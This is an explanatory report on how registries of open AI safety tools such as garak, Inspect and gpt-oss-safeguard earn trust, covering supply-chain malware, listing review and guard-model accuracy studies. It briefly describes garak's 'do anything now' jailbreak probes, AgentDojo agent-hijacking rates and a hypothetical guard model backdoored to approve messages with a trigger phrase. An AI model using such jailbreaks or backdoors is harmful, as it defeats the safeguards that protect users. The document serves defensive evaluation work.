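# How registries of open AI safety tools can earn and keep trust

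## What is being catalogued, and what does a listing claim?

Open AI safety tools are programs and models that anyone can download to test an AI system or screen its inputs and outputs. Most deal with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Companies, government institutes, universities and volunteers publish these tools, usually free of charge, and people find them through public catalogues. A registry is any such catalogue, whether or not it also stores the tools. A listing is one tool's entry in the registry, and the curator is the person or body that decides what to list, label and remove.

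Many users treat a listing as a sign that someone has checked the tool. Sometimes someone has, but quite often the curator has checked only that the link works, or has stated at the top of the page that the tools were not checked. How much this matters depends on what the tools do and what goes wrong when they fail.

### Guard models, evaluation harnesses and red-teaming tools

A guard model classifies the inputs or outputs of another AI system as safe or unsafe. OpenAI released one called gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes, that applies rules written by the user. It takes a written policy and the content to judge, and returns a conclusion with the reasoning behind it (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). For example, a video game forum could write a policy on posts that discuss cheating and run every new post through the model. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library adds an instruction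 to end the reply with VIOLATION or SAFE, so that another program can act on the result (Mozilla.ai, *gpt-oss-safeguard* documentation page).

A wrong verdict can let a harmful post through or block someone who did nothing wrong, and nothing alerts the forum to either error. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. Because a single miss makes the whole answer wrong, these scores do not mean that most single verdicts are wrong. But OpenAI warns that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

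An evaluation, or eval, is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure what an AI model does. An evaluation harness is the software that runs evaluations on a model and records the scores. *Inspect* is a harness from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Its welcome page includes a small example that tests whether a model can keep track of what different people believe. The dataset holds short stories, each with a question and a target answer. In one story, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry. The question is where she will look for it, and the target is "pantry". Components called solvers prompt the model to reason step by step, collect its answer and have the model criticise it. A scorer then compares the result with the target. The example uses a language model as the grader because free text rarely matches a target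 word for word.

The user gets a score and a log. If the scorer is faulty or the targets are wrong, the score looks the same as a correct one, and a developer may release a model based on it.

A red-teaming tool probes an AI system for failures by sending it adversarial inputs. The chip company NVIDIA develops one called garak. The paper *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool's four main components. Generators connect garak to the system under test. Probes send prompts to that system, and each probe is designed to elicit one kind of failure. Buffs can vary the prompts first, for example by paraphrasing or encoding them. Detectors then check the replies for the failure. For example, one family of probes uses "do anything now" prompts, an old trick for getting a model to ignore its rules, and the matching detector searches the reply for phrases such as "Developer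 Mode" or "successfully jailbroken". NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the page from which most users install the tool, currently lists more than 190 probes. By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt. It then prints a tally, such as 840/840 if the detector found no failure in any of 840 replies. A separate hit log records the attempts that succeeded.

A wrong tally can be falsely reassuring. A detector that looks for fixed phrases will miss a reply that complies using different wording, so the tally won't count that failure. Derczynski and colleagues write that nobody can know the full set of vulnerabilities even for a single model, so garak cannot give a comprehensive answer about security, and it would be "pointless" to treat its results as a benchmark.

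All of this assumes that the tool is not malicious. To test a commercial model, both garak and Inspect need the user's API key, a secret code that gives access to a paid account. Users who follow either tool's instructions store the key where the program can read it, so a malicious version of either would have immediate access to it.

### What it means to install a package

A package is a bundle of reusable code, with a name and a version number, that a developer publishes and others install with one command. To install garak, for example, a user types "python -m pip install -U garak", and the program pip fetches the newest release from PyPI, the Python Package Index. Developers publish and install packages through package ecosystems such as PyPI and its JavaScript counterpart, npm.

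The UK AI Security Institute's page *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) shows most of the vocabulary in use. The package is a library of ready-made evals that run on Inspect, and version 0.22.0 was released on 25 September 2026. The page lists fourteen dependencies, which are the packages that this one needs to run. The installer also fetches these, along with whatever they depend on. The package requires Inspect 0.3.261 or later, so two people who install inspect-evals 0.22.0 a month apart may be running different code.

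A maintainer is someone with the right to change and release a project, and need not be its author. The author field on the same page names the UK AI Security Institute, but the description further down names Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, as the library's maintainer. Someone who installs the library because they trust the institute should know that another organisation maintains it.

The upstream repository, which the registry points to, is where a tool's developers keep its code. Each saved state of the code is a commit, and each commit has a hash, a 40-character string computed from its contents and history. Changing even one letter in a file produces a different hash. Pinning a listing means fixing it to one exact version, usually by this hash. An unpinned link leads to whatever version is in the repository when someone follows it.

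A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record gives a security flaw in a package a standard public identifier, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same flaw. Other databases number their own entries. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, warned a security mailing list in March 2026 that a release of LiteLLM, which gives programs a common way to call many AI models, contained code to steal credentials. The message referred readers to a GitHub advisory and to entry PYSEC-2026-2 in a database of Python flaws. depscope's automated report, *garak*, lists LiteLLM among the 58 dependencies of the red-teaming tool garak 0.14.1, so a person can install garak and receive LiteLLM without having heard of it.

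### From link lists to hosting hubs

The simplest registry is a list of links, such as *awesome-safety-tools* from ROOST, an organisation that promotes open-source tools for online safety. Its fourteen headings range from hash matching (spotting copies of known illegal images) to red-teaming datasets. Each entry has a link, a name, often the maker and about a line of description. The entry for garak describes it only as a "Framework for adversarial testing and model evaluation" and names NVIDIA. The list also includes gpt-oss-safeguard, Meta's guard model Llama Guard and the red-teaming tool Promptfoo, but not Inspect. Many entries are general infrastructure with no particular tie to AI safety, such as the spam filter SpamAssassin and the message broker RabbitMQ. No entry gives a version, a date of last review or a test result. ROOST states in the introduction that the list "is not an endorsement"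 but an attempt to map the available technology, and anyone may propose an addition.

A directory describes each tool at more length and in a fixed form. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which includes entries for *Inspect* and *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. The garak entry has three paragraphs of description and fields for details such as the licence and the stage of risk management. It ends with a notice that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". The OECD's name at the top of the page probably influences a hurried reader more than the notice at the bottom.

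In a register of pointers, each listing leads to one exact version of a tool that is hosted elsewhere. Inspect Evals, the project behind the library described above, has accepted new evals only in this form since May 2026. Each listing gives the address of the upstream repository and a 40-character commit hash, which pins the listing to the code as it stood at that commit. Users download that version, even if the authors later change their eval, until someone proposes a new pin. According to the project's guide, whoever changes the pin is vouching for the eval at the new commit. In a list of links without pins, a recommendation carries over without notice to whatever the authors upload later.

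A hosting hub stores the files themselves, as Hugging Face does for models and datasets and PyPI does for Python packages. The Hugging Face page for OpenAI's guard model *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* carries a warning that the model works correctly only with one prompt format. On PyPI, NVIDIA's page for garak 0.18.0 shows a hash for each file but no provenance, meaning no verifiable record of who built the file, from what source and by what process. The page also carries a notice that PyPI is a "repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them", though PyPI staff do try to find and remove malicious packages. Hubs can remove the files themselves, whereas other curators can only delete a link.

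The same tool often appears in several registries. Someone who finds garak on ROOST's list, in the OECD catalogue and on PyPI may think that three organizations have reviewed it, but all three have declined to vouch for it.

### Six claims that a reader may take from a listing

"It's on the list" can stand for at least six different beliefs:

1. The author is who the listing says.
2. The file is unaltered since its publisher uploaded it.
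3. The code is not malicious.
4. Someone maintains the tool.
5. The tool does what it claims.
6. The person vouching for it is independent of the people who made it.

If a registry lists a guard model under the name of a university laboratory, for example, any one of the six claims can be true while the other five are false.

| The only true claim | What is wrong with the rest |
|---|---|
| The author is who the listing says | The laboratory did make the model, but the student in charge left years ago, having written the glowing listing. An intruder has since swapped the file for one that steals passwords and calls every post safe. |
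| The file is unaltered | An impostor uploaded a password stealer in the laboratory's name, praised it from a second account and never touched it again. |
| The code is not malicious | A hobbyist posted a model in the laboratory's name, recommended it and lost interest. A server fault later scrambled the file. It harms nobody's computer and catches nothing. |
| Someone maintains the tool | An impostor releases and recommends a new password stealer every week. It classifies nothing, and a rival thief tampers with each download. |
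| The tool does what it claims | An impostor posted and praised a copy of a good guard model, then abandoned it. An intruder hid a password stealer in the file and left the classifier working, so that nobody would notice. |
| The person vouching is independent | An outside reviewer, having read only the description, recommends an impostor's abandoned password stealer, which classifies nothing and which a rival thief has altered. |

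The same gaps appear in real cases, though less neatly. LiteLLM (2026) reported that on 21 October 2026 the project's own release pipeline built, signed and published a version containing credential-stealing malware. The publisher was genuine, the signature was valid and the project was actively maintained. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the package stayed on PyPI for about two hours and that the security company Wiz put the downloads at about 49,000.

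A listing may not be independent even when nothing else is wrong with it. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presents gpt-oss-safeguard as the result of months of joint technical work with OpenAI, and the two organisations released the model together. ROOST also lists the model, in an entry that names only OpenAI. This is not improper, particularly on a list that disclaims endorsement, but readers who take the listing as an outside opinion are mistaken.

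Labels can also mislead by leaving out whether a tool does its job. depscope rates garak 0.14.1 "safe to use", with a health score of 64 out of 100. The score adds up points for maintenance, popularity, security, maturity and community. Garak gets full marks for maintenance and security and none for popularity. No part of the score measures whether garak finds weaknesses in a model, which is the reason to install it.

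### How far the comparison with software packages goes

Package ecosystems are useful evidence about AI safety registries because many safety tools are packages. Garak, Inspect and the Inspect Evals library all install from PyPI and depend on other people's code. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) examined 48 open-source projects in common production use for AI. Together, the projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, which led to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code, more than any curator will read. Package ecosystems are also older than registries of safety tools, so people have had years to study abandoned projects and hijacked releases on npm and PyPI.

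The comparison is weaker for guard models, whose behaviour depends on their weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. A reviewer can, at least in principle, read source code and work out what it will do with a given input, but nobody can do that by reading a file of weights. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and prompt templates, from trained ones, whose behaviour "cannot be inferred from inspection alone".

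Hashes also prove less about models than about ordinary software. An outsider can sometimes rebuild an ordinary program from its source and compare hashes, and a mismatch reveals tampering. This check doesn't work for a trained model, because small differences in rounding and in the order of calculations compound over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. The hash of a guard model therefore shows which file the user has, but not how the file was made. If an attacker had corrupted the training so that the model approved any message containing a certain phrase, the file's hash would still match the published one. Models also change for innocent reasons. People often compress them by storing the numbers less precisely, and the compressed copy may keep the original's name but judge borderline cases differently.

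The written reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard may not make up for this. A person can read it, but OpenAI warns that it can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to apply.

Harnesses and red-teaming tools can also rely on models. The grader in Inspect's example is a language model, and some of garak's detectors are trained classifiers. NVIDIA keeps large model files out of garak's repository, so users load them from places such as Hugging Face. A reviewer could read every line of garak at a pinned commit and still not know how one of those classifiers will classify a reply. To find out, someone has to run it on replies whose correct labels are already known.

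## How do registries decide what to list?

Until May 2026, volunteers and staff at Inspect Evals tested each new eval before the project accepted it. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) described this work in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* after eight months, when the collection held more than 70 evals. Contributors ran leading models on part of the new eval and compared the scores with the original implementation's. If the scores differed by more than 5%, someone had to find out why. Such differences were fairly common, because authors often don't publish settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Someone also read the logs by hand to confirm that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks, since a broken tool inside an eval makes a model look less capable than it is.

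The tests gave users some reason to believe that an eval did what it claimed, but they were expensive. Contributors were supposed to run the whole dataset where they could, but they often ran a random sample, capped at $100 or 10 to 20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues warn that sampling can miss rare cases that matter. Someone also had to repeat the manual tests whenever an implementation changed.

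### Why Inspect Evals stopped accepting code

The UK AI Security Institute had hoped that a shared collection of benchmarks would save work. When it introduced Inspect Evals, it complained that organisations were each building their own versions of the same benchmarks, with little peer review. With the benchmarks in one package, anyone could run one with a single command.

By about September 2025 the collection had grown to more than 90 evals and the team could not keep up. Arcadia Impact, which then managed the project, estimated in its funding request, *inspect evals*, that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time (presumably a week) to answer most bug reports and code submissions within its target times, but expected to have fewer than 45. It had asked the institute to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff but got money for 1.2. Users told the team that they did not trust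 some of the implementations and were running their own checks, so several organisations were again doing the same work. Some evals had stopped working when Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of a library they relied on. Arcadia Impact warned that evals could also start to behave differently without anyone noticing.

Inspect Evals' *About the Register* attributes the team's change of policy to two conflicts, one of which is between stability and ease of use. An eval should give the same result next year as it does today, which is a reason to fix the exact version of every dependency. But evals in a single package share one set of dependencies. If one eval needs version 3 of a library and another needs version 4, nobody can install both versions at once. Giving each eval its own isolated environment solves this but requires more set-up from everyone.

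The other conflict is between quality and accessibility. Users want reliable evals, and the team knows of no easy way to guarantee reliability without thorough checking. But if every author has to go through that first, fewer will submit evals.

The project stopped accepting code for new evals on 8 May 2026, when its package held more than 120. Authors now keep their evals in their own repositories and submit a short file that points there. The older evals stay in the package and work as before.

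This largely settles the first conflict, because users install each new eval separately and one can no longer break another. The second conflict remains, and the team has mostly chosen accessibility. It calls its present checks on outside evals "fairly minimal". Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* keeps the old code quality standards as a checklist for authors to review their own work, but the project no longer enforces them. The team plans to publish quality information next to each listing so that users can decide for themselves, and it may later set minimum standards for entry. Arcadia Impact's funding request had presented the collection as the alternative to unmaintained research code scattered across individual repositories. But new listings now point to individual repositories, where maintenance depends on each author.

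The Inspect Evals team cites helm/charts as its precedent. Helm installs applications on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and a chart is the bundle of files that describes one application. Helm's developers first kept the charts in a single repository. The team says this grew too large to sustain, so the charts moved to their authors' repositories and a central site called Artifact Hub began helping people find them. The comparison holds for workload, but the team gives no figures on whether charts broke more often after the move or whether more bad ones got through, so users of evals can't learn from it what to expect.

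The team also names Docker Official Images, a set of ready-made software environments, as a model, but this one supports selecting for quality. In *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, a conceptual paper on how institutions admit outside software, Brandes (2026) observes that institutions treat an official image quite differently from an arbitrary one on the same site. A registry that only links to tools can still be selective about which ones it lists.

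### One submission, step by step

Suppose a researcher named Dana has written an eval called dose-check. It asks a chatbot 300 questions about combining common medicines, and a scorer marks each answer as safe or dangerous. The code is in her public GitHub repository, and she wants the eval listed on the Inspect Evals Register.

The Inspect Evals submission guide sets three requirements for Dana's repository. It must contain a pyproject.toml file, which gives an installer the package's name and dependencies. It must declare Inspect as a dependency. Dana must also mark each task in the code with the label @task so that Inspect can recognise it. The same project's FAQ in *About the Register* lists a fourth requirement, that she pin external assets, meaning any data or other files the eval fetches from elsewhere.

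The difference matters if Dana keeps her 300 questions on Hugging Face and her code downloads the latest version. She could then rewrite half of them without changing the code or the commit hash in her listing. None of the checks the project describes covers this, so an author who follows only the submission guide can get a listing that pins the version of the code but not of the questions.

Dana next writes eval.yaml, a text file with labelled fields. She enters a title, a description, the name and location of each task, her repository's address, the 40-character hash of the commit she wants to list, and the people who maintain the eval. She can add a table of results, with the commit that produced them. A command checks the file and generates her listing page. The page is short and links to her repository for details of the dataset, the scorer and how she validated the eval, so readers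 mostly get Dana's own account of whether dose-check works.

The submission guide tells authors to submit the file by opening a pull request, which is a proposed change to the registry's repository. But according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, released on 23 November 2026, the project accepts pull requests only from pre-approved contributors. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload logs that demonstrate it. The same wording appeared in version 0.22.0 on 25 September. The rule is stricter than the *Technical Contribution Guide*, which welcomes bug fixes from anyone who follows the process.

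It is unclear whether the rule applies to new listings, because in both releases the notice restricting pull requests comes directly after an invitation to add evals to the Register. The FAQ says an author can also open a registration issue, which requests a listing without changing the files. Outsiders may now use that route, with someone who has approval making the change, but the project has not said so explicitly. This example assumes that Dana has approval and opens a pull request.

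Five automatic checks run first, and nobody can waive them. The pull request may add no more than ten listings. The eval.yaml file must have all the required fields in the right form. The repository must be public and on GitHub. The hash must be a full 40 characters and match a commit in that repository. Neither the eval's name nor its task names may clash with any already in the collection. If Dana's pull request fails a check, she corrects the file and the checks run again.

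The check for duplicates only covers names within Inspect Evals. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Evals*, a wider list for users of Inspect, the benchmark Frontier-CS appears twice. The version from Inspect Evals has 238 problems, 172 algorithmic and 66 research. The other version, from a collection called Inspect Harbor, has only the 172 algorithmic problems. Two people could therefore report Frontier-CS scores based on different sets of problems.

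Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then reviews the submission. It checks that each task exists where Dana says it does, that the file builds a task with a dataset and a scorer, and that her title and description match what the code does. It also looks for security problems: code that mines cryptocurrency, steals credentials or runs arbitrary commands, and evals that let a model's code run on the user's machine instead of in an isolated environment. If Claude finds an existing eval with a similar name, Dana gets a warning but can still proceed.

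The project calls the second check "runnability", but as described it checks what the code contains, and plenty of code looks complete but fails when someone tries it. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 benchmarks on the safety of language models, published between late 2022 and late 2024. Two doctoral researchers independently followed the instructions for each available repository and gave up if the code still wouldn't run after four hours. Only 39% ran without modification. That figure appears to be 12 of all 31 benchmarks, including four with no public repository, so the share among those with code is probably closer to 44%. Dana's eval has an advantage over many of these because it uses a standard framework, but it can go on the Register without Claude or anyone else running it.

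If Claude blocks the submission, Dana can change the code and try again. If she thinks Claude is wrong, she can comment "/appeal", which alerts the Register's maintainers on Slack. A maintainer can waive any block with a comment, even a security block. Waivers are necessary because a security eval may have good reason to contain code that looks like an attack. A listed tool may therefore have failed the security review and been listed anyway because a maintainer judged it harmless.

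Before accepting the listing into the Register, a reviewer notifies everyone Dana named as a maintainer and asks for an acknowledgement. If she had listed a well-known professor's account, the professor would at least have a chance to object. This check would not stop an impostor who names only their own accounts.

Six months later, Dana finds that her scorer marks some dangerous answers as safe. She fixes it in her own repository, but the pin still points to the old scorer. To update the pin, she puts the new hash in eval.yaml and opens another pull request. The automatic checks and Claude's review run again.

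The results table may be out of date, because Inspect Evals suggests, but does not require, that authors consider new results when an update changes how the eval behaves. Claude's review also doesn't run when someone edits only the results, the tags or the maintainers' names. Dana could therefore replace her scores with better ones. The automatic checks would still run, but they don't test whether scores are true, so only the human reviewer might notice a false one.

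Set against the six claims from the previous section, the process does most for the second, that the file is unaltered:

| Step | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Size, schema and repository access | None | The listing is in order and the link works |
| Commit hash | The file is unaltered | Data and dependencies outside the repository can change |
| Duplicate check | The author is genuine, slightly | An impostor can't reuse a listed name but can invent a new one |
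| Claude's check of tasks, runnability and description | The tool does what it claims, in part | Nobody has to run the eval or check its scores |
| Claude's security check | The code is not malicious | The review can miss things, and a maintainer can waive a block |
| Notice to named maintainers | The author is genuine and someone maintains the tool, slightly | It shows at most that somebody answered on the day |
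| Change of pin | The file is unaltered and someone maintains the tool | The old version stays listed until somebody acts |

No step supports the sixth claim, that the person vouching is independent. Dana vouches for her own work at the start and whenever she changes the pin. Claude and the human reviewer are separate from her, although it is debatable how far an AI reviewer counts as an independent check.

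The old process had not settled the fifth claim either. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) examined 124 evals from Inspect Evals at a single commit to see whether a published result could be reconstructed from the evidence that came with each. For 110 of them, it could not. The most common reason, in 47 cases, was that nothing tied the necessary evidence to the published claim. In another 35, the recorded outputs needed for a comparison were missing. Most of the 110 evals could probably run today, so these results don't mean they are faulty. But a new run produces new data, which Qin and Tong point out cannot show how an earlier result came about.

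A table of scores in a listing is less informative than it looks. AgentDojo tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent, and a lower attack success rate is better. Under the published counting rule, Google's Gemini 2.0 did better than GPT-4o-mini, with 20.8% against 27.2%. Under another documented rule for counting the same attacks, GPT-4o-mini did better, with 19.7% against Gemini's 32.0%. Claude 3.5 came first under both rules. If Dana's listing has a single number for each model, readers need to know her counting rule to rank the models.

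### Does a pinned commit also fix the dependencies?

A commit hash fixes the versions of a tool's dependencies only if the repository contains a lockfile and the user's installer follows it. The hash covers the files in Dana's repository, but her dependencies are other people's packages, and her pyproject.toml file usually gives a range of acceptable versions for them. Version 0.30.0 of the inspect-evals package, a typical example, specifies an exact version for only one of its fifteen dependencies.

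A lockfile records the exact version an installer chose for every package. Inspect Evals generates its instructions for uv, an installer from the company Astral. According to Astral's *Locking and syncing*, uv keeps the versions in an existing lockfile even when newer ones come out, unless the project's requirements rule out the locked versions. If there is no lockfile, uv creates one at installation, using the versions available that day.

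If Dana commits her lockfile, two people who install dose-check with uv a year apart should get the same packages, but they may not if she leaves it out. The Register doesn't require a lockfile, and it allows other installers, which may ignore uv's lockfile.

Chu and colleagues describe benchmarks that used OpenAI's Python library without naming a version. When OpenAI released version 1.0, which changed how programs call the library, the benchmark code stopped running. Each user then had to repair it, and different repairs can lead to different scores. A change in how a dependency splits text or rounds numbers is harder to notice than a crash, because it may shift dose-check's scores while the code still runs and its commit hash stays the same.

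The security review also may not cover dependencies. Inspect Evals describes Claude's task as checking the upstream code but doesn't mention reviewing the packages that code depends on. Astral partly addresses this gap with an option that checks the lockfile against a database of known malware and stops the installation if it finds a match. The option is still in preview, and users have to switch it on.

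### What the OECD means by vetting

The OECD catalogue covers far more than evals, and it adds tools in two ways. According to the OECD's *About the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, anyone may submit a tool, whether or not they made it. The OECD also imports popular projects from GitHub automatically, so a tool can be listed without its author asking. It measures popularity by stars, which users click to bookmark a project, and forks, which are copies that others make to work on, but people can fake both.

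The OECD gives two different thresholds for listing GitHub projects in its catalogue. It says that most of its technical tools are GitHub projects in the 99th percentile for stars and forks, but further down the same page it gives the threshold for automatic import as the 90th percentile for each of its AI principles. Out of 1,000 repositories, the 90th-percentile rule would admit about 100, and only about 10 of those would be in the 99th percentile, so the two figures are hard to reconcile unless the OECD ranks projects within different groups. One of the figures is probably left over from an earlier version of the rule.

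ChatGPT fills in some of the labels on each imported tool, such as the AI principle it serves, its purpose and its intended users. The OECD says a review follows "to ensure data quality". An error in these labels would mostly make a tool harder to find.

The organisation also has a removal rule, which link lists often lack. Twice a year it encourages organisations to update their entries, and it removes any "initiative" that goes two years without an update. It isn't clear whether the update must be to the code or to the catalogue entry. If it's the entry, a developer could keep an abandoned tool listed by editing its description, and an active project could lose its listing because nobody updated the entry.

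OECD staff probably vet the entries in the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but not the tools themselves. The OECD says in its FAQ that its Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity", while a note at the foot of the catalogue says that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed". These statements seem to contradict each other, but an editor can delete advertising, correct a category and ask for a missing licence without installing the software.

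The entries from autumn 2026 fit this reading. All are similar in length and neutral in tone, whoever made the tool. The entry for xsoft comply, a Korean product for keeping legal records of what an AI system does, ends with the caveat that the tool is at an early stage and "does not certify compliance". The entry for an unofficial checklist based on the work of the security organisation OWASP includes a note that OWASP has not endorsed it. Vendors rarely volunteer such caveats, so somebody has probably edited the text for objectivity.

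The claim that entries are vetted for accuracy is harder to defend. The OECD says on the disclosures page of its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* that it and its partners ask contributors to verify their own submissions and "do not independently verify the accuracy, completeness, or validity" of what they receive. At most, vetting for accuracy can mean comparing an entry with what the maker says elsewhere. If a company claims on its website that its guard model catches 99% of attacks, an entry that repeats the figure would pass. The disclaimer is a better guide for readers than the claim of vetting. Of the six claims, an OECD entry weakly supports the fourth, through the two-year rule, and offers little support for the others.

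### Open publication and review before entry

Package ecosystems have faced the same choice. On npm and PyPI, anyone with an account can publish, and a release is normally available within minutes. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, and CRAN, the main archive of packages for the statistical language R, review packages before accepting them.

*Changes on CRAN* (Hornik, Ligges and Zeileis, 2025) reports that CRAN received 7,066 submissions from October to December 2025. About 53% of the final decisions were to publish and 47% were to reject. Two-thirds of the rejections and more than half of the acceptances were fully automatic. These figures include updates to existing packages, and authors can fix and resubmit rejected packages, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how much software CRAN permanently excludes.

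First-time authors wait longest. The R Observatory's *Queue Stages* shows that their packages go into a separate queue, where the CRAN team inspects them by hand. In August 2025, an author asked on a mailing list about a submission. Ligges (2025), in *Svar*, replied that the team typically answers within ten working days, that only two had passed, and that more than 100 newcomers had submitted packages within three days. A PyPI author could have released several corrected versions in that time.

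CRAN's review is best at catching breakage. Before CRAN accepts an update to a package, it tests the other packages that depend on it. Such tests can catch problems like the Hugging Face update that stopped some evals working, provided the evals are in the same archive. CRAN also removes packages after accepting them. Its quarterly reports for 2025 add up to 1,725 packages moved out of the active collection and 2,226 new ones added. Authors brought back 610 archived packages that year. The published process for Inspect Evals includes no such repeated testing of accepted listings.

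Review before entry still leaves a lot unexamined. R Works' *New CRAN Packages* found that 40 of one month's 323 new packages had no introductory file, detailed guide or repository link. They had passed CRAN's tests, but a stranger would struggle to find out what they were for. An equivalent guard model would install cleanly but come with no information about which harms it detects.

These figures also don't show that review keeps malware out. Showing that would require comparing the rates of malicious releases on CRAN and PyPI, and allowing for how much more attackers stand to gain from PyPI's larger audience. Because CRAN accepts some submissions automatically, an attacker who took over an established maintainer's account might get a malicious update through if it passed every technical test, without anyone looking at it. A delay does give others time to notice a bad release, whereas users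 could install the malicious LiteLLM version as soon as it reached PyPI.

The Inspect Evals Register falls between the two models. It checks each listing before entry, as CRAN does, but it tests much less. The people who install a tool have to make any checks the registry leaves out. Brandes proposes that institutions should ask more of outside software the more power they give it, and scores both from 0 to 3. If an engineer runs dose-check on a work laptop with a secret API key, the eval's power scores about 2. The pinned commit scores 2 for identity, which is enough, whereas a name that could later point to a different file would score 1. But the engineer downloads the code straight from the public internet, so its route in scores 0. By Brandes's scale, the institution should copy the code to a server it controls and approve it there, or run the eval somewhere with no access to anything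 valuable. The scale rests on argument rather than measurement, but it identifies work that the Register leaves to the institution, however carefully Dana fills in her form.

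## How would anyone know that a listed tool works?

None of the registries described so far tests whether a guard model catches harmful content, but outside researchers sometimes do. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models from companies such as Meta, Google and IBM. Each model judged 1,445 harmful and harmless prompts. Young took 1,300 of them from public datasets and wrote the other 145 for the study.

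Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it got 91.0% of the public prompts right and only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but its accuracy was much lower on the public prompts, at 56.2%, and fell to 49.7% on the new ones.

Qwen3Guard's overall score obscures its much lower accuracy on new prompts because they make up only a tenth of the test. The model got about 1,183 of the 1,300 public prompts right and 49 of the 145 new ones, for a total of 1,232 out of 1,445, or 85.3%. If it had got every new prompt wrong, it would still have scored 81.9% and come second.

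### Testing the test

Young suspects contamination, meaning that a model saw the test questions during training. A guard that has seen a prompt with the label "harmful" can remember the label instead of judging the prompt. But the new prompts are also less openly harmful than most of the public ones, so they would probably be harder even for a guard that had seen neither set. Young accepts that the fall doesn't prove contamination.

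It is also hard to say which prompts a model hasn't seen. *GuardNet* (2026), a paper by the developers of a rival to the detector protectai-v2, reports that protectai-v2 got a perfect score on a test that overlaps with public data, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. The paper's own test of "unseen" prompts uses JailbreakBench, which Young counts as a public dataset.

The new set is also badly balanced, with 135 harmful prompts and only 10 harmless ones. A program that blocked everything would score 93.1% on it, while the best guard scored 51.0%. Hu (2026) warns in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of content moderation models, that a test with only harmful items rewards a model for flagging everything. The imbalance may have helped the two guards whose scores fell least, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B. In the full test, each failed on more than a third of the harmless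 prompts, while none of the other eight failed on more than 12%.

The imbalance doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's 57-point fall. Young's figures imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. The size of the new set doesn't explain the fall either, because the margin of error with 145 prompts is only about 8 points. That margin is still too large to separate guards that scored 47%, 50% and 51% on the new prompts.

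Some of the labels are debatable. Young's examples of adversarial prompts include a customer who asks for a late refund after a death in the family. A shop's chatbot may have to refuse the refund, but few people would call the request unsafe, and a guard that lets it through is arguably working correctly.

The paper also has errors that a reader can find with simple arithmetic. The rows of its dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, but the table gives the total as 1,445. The accuracy figures only work out with the lower number, so the table probably includes 100 harmless prompts that Young didn't use. This doesn't affect the main result.

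A more serious discrepancy concerns Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. According to the text, it allowed 12.5% of harmful prompts, but the results table implies that it failed to catch about 50%. The likely reason is that many of its answers weren't readable as verdicts, and the table counts those as wrong. In about 11% of cases, the model answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of judging it. Far fewer harmful prompts will get through if the user's software blocks prompts that lack a readable verdict than if it allows those prompts.

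### Do other comparisons agree?

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. Eight of them appear to be the same as Young's. The paper scored the guards by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful items that the guard flags. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is low if either one is low.

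| Guard model | Accuracy, Young (%) | F1 on prompts, Wu and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8 | 86.4 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4 | 49.4 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.7 | 86.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9 | 48.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4 | 73.1 |
| Llama Guard 7B | 38.0 | 39.9 |

The studies agree on the top two and last place, but not on the middle of the ranking. Young found that the smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 did better than the larger ones, and suggested that smaller models may generalise better. Wu and colleagues found that the larger versions did better in both families. The choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement, because Young's results still put the smaller models ahead when converted to F1. Language doesn't explain it either, because the order is the same on the English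 prompts alone.

The studies even disagree about which mistake ShieldGemma makes more often. In Young's test, it let through nearly all the harmless prompts but missed more than half of the harmful ones. Wu and colleagues found that it wrongly blocks safe content much more often than it misses harmful content. Hu's result is closer to Young's, with the 9B version missing 50.2% of harmful items.

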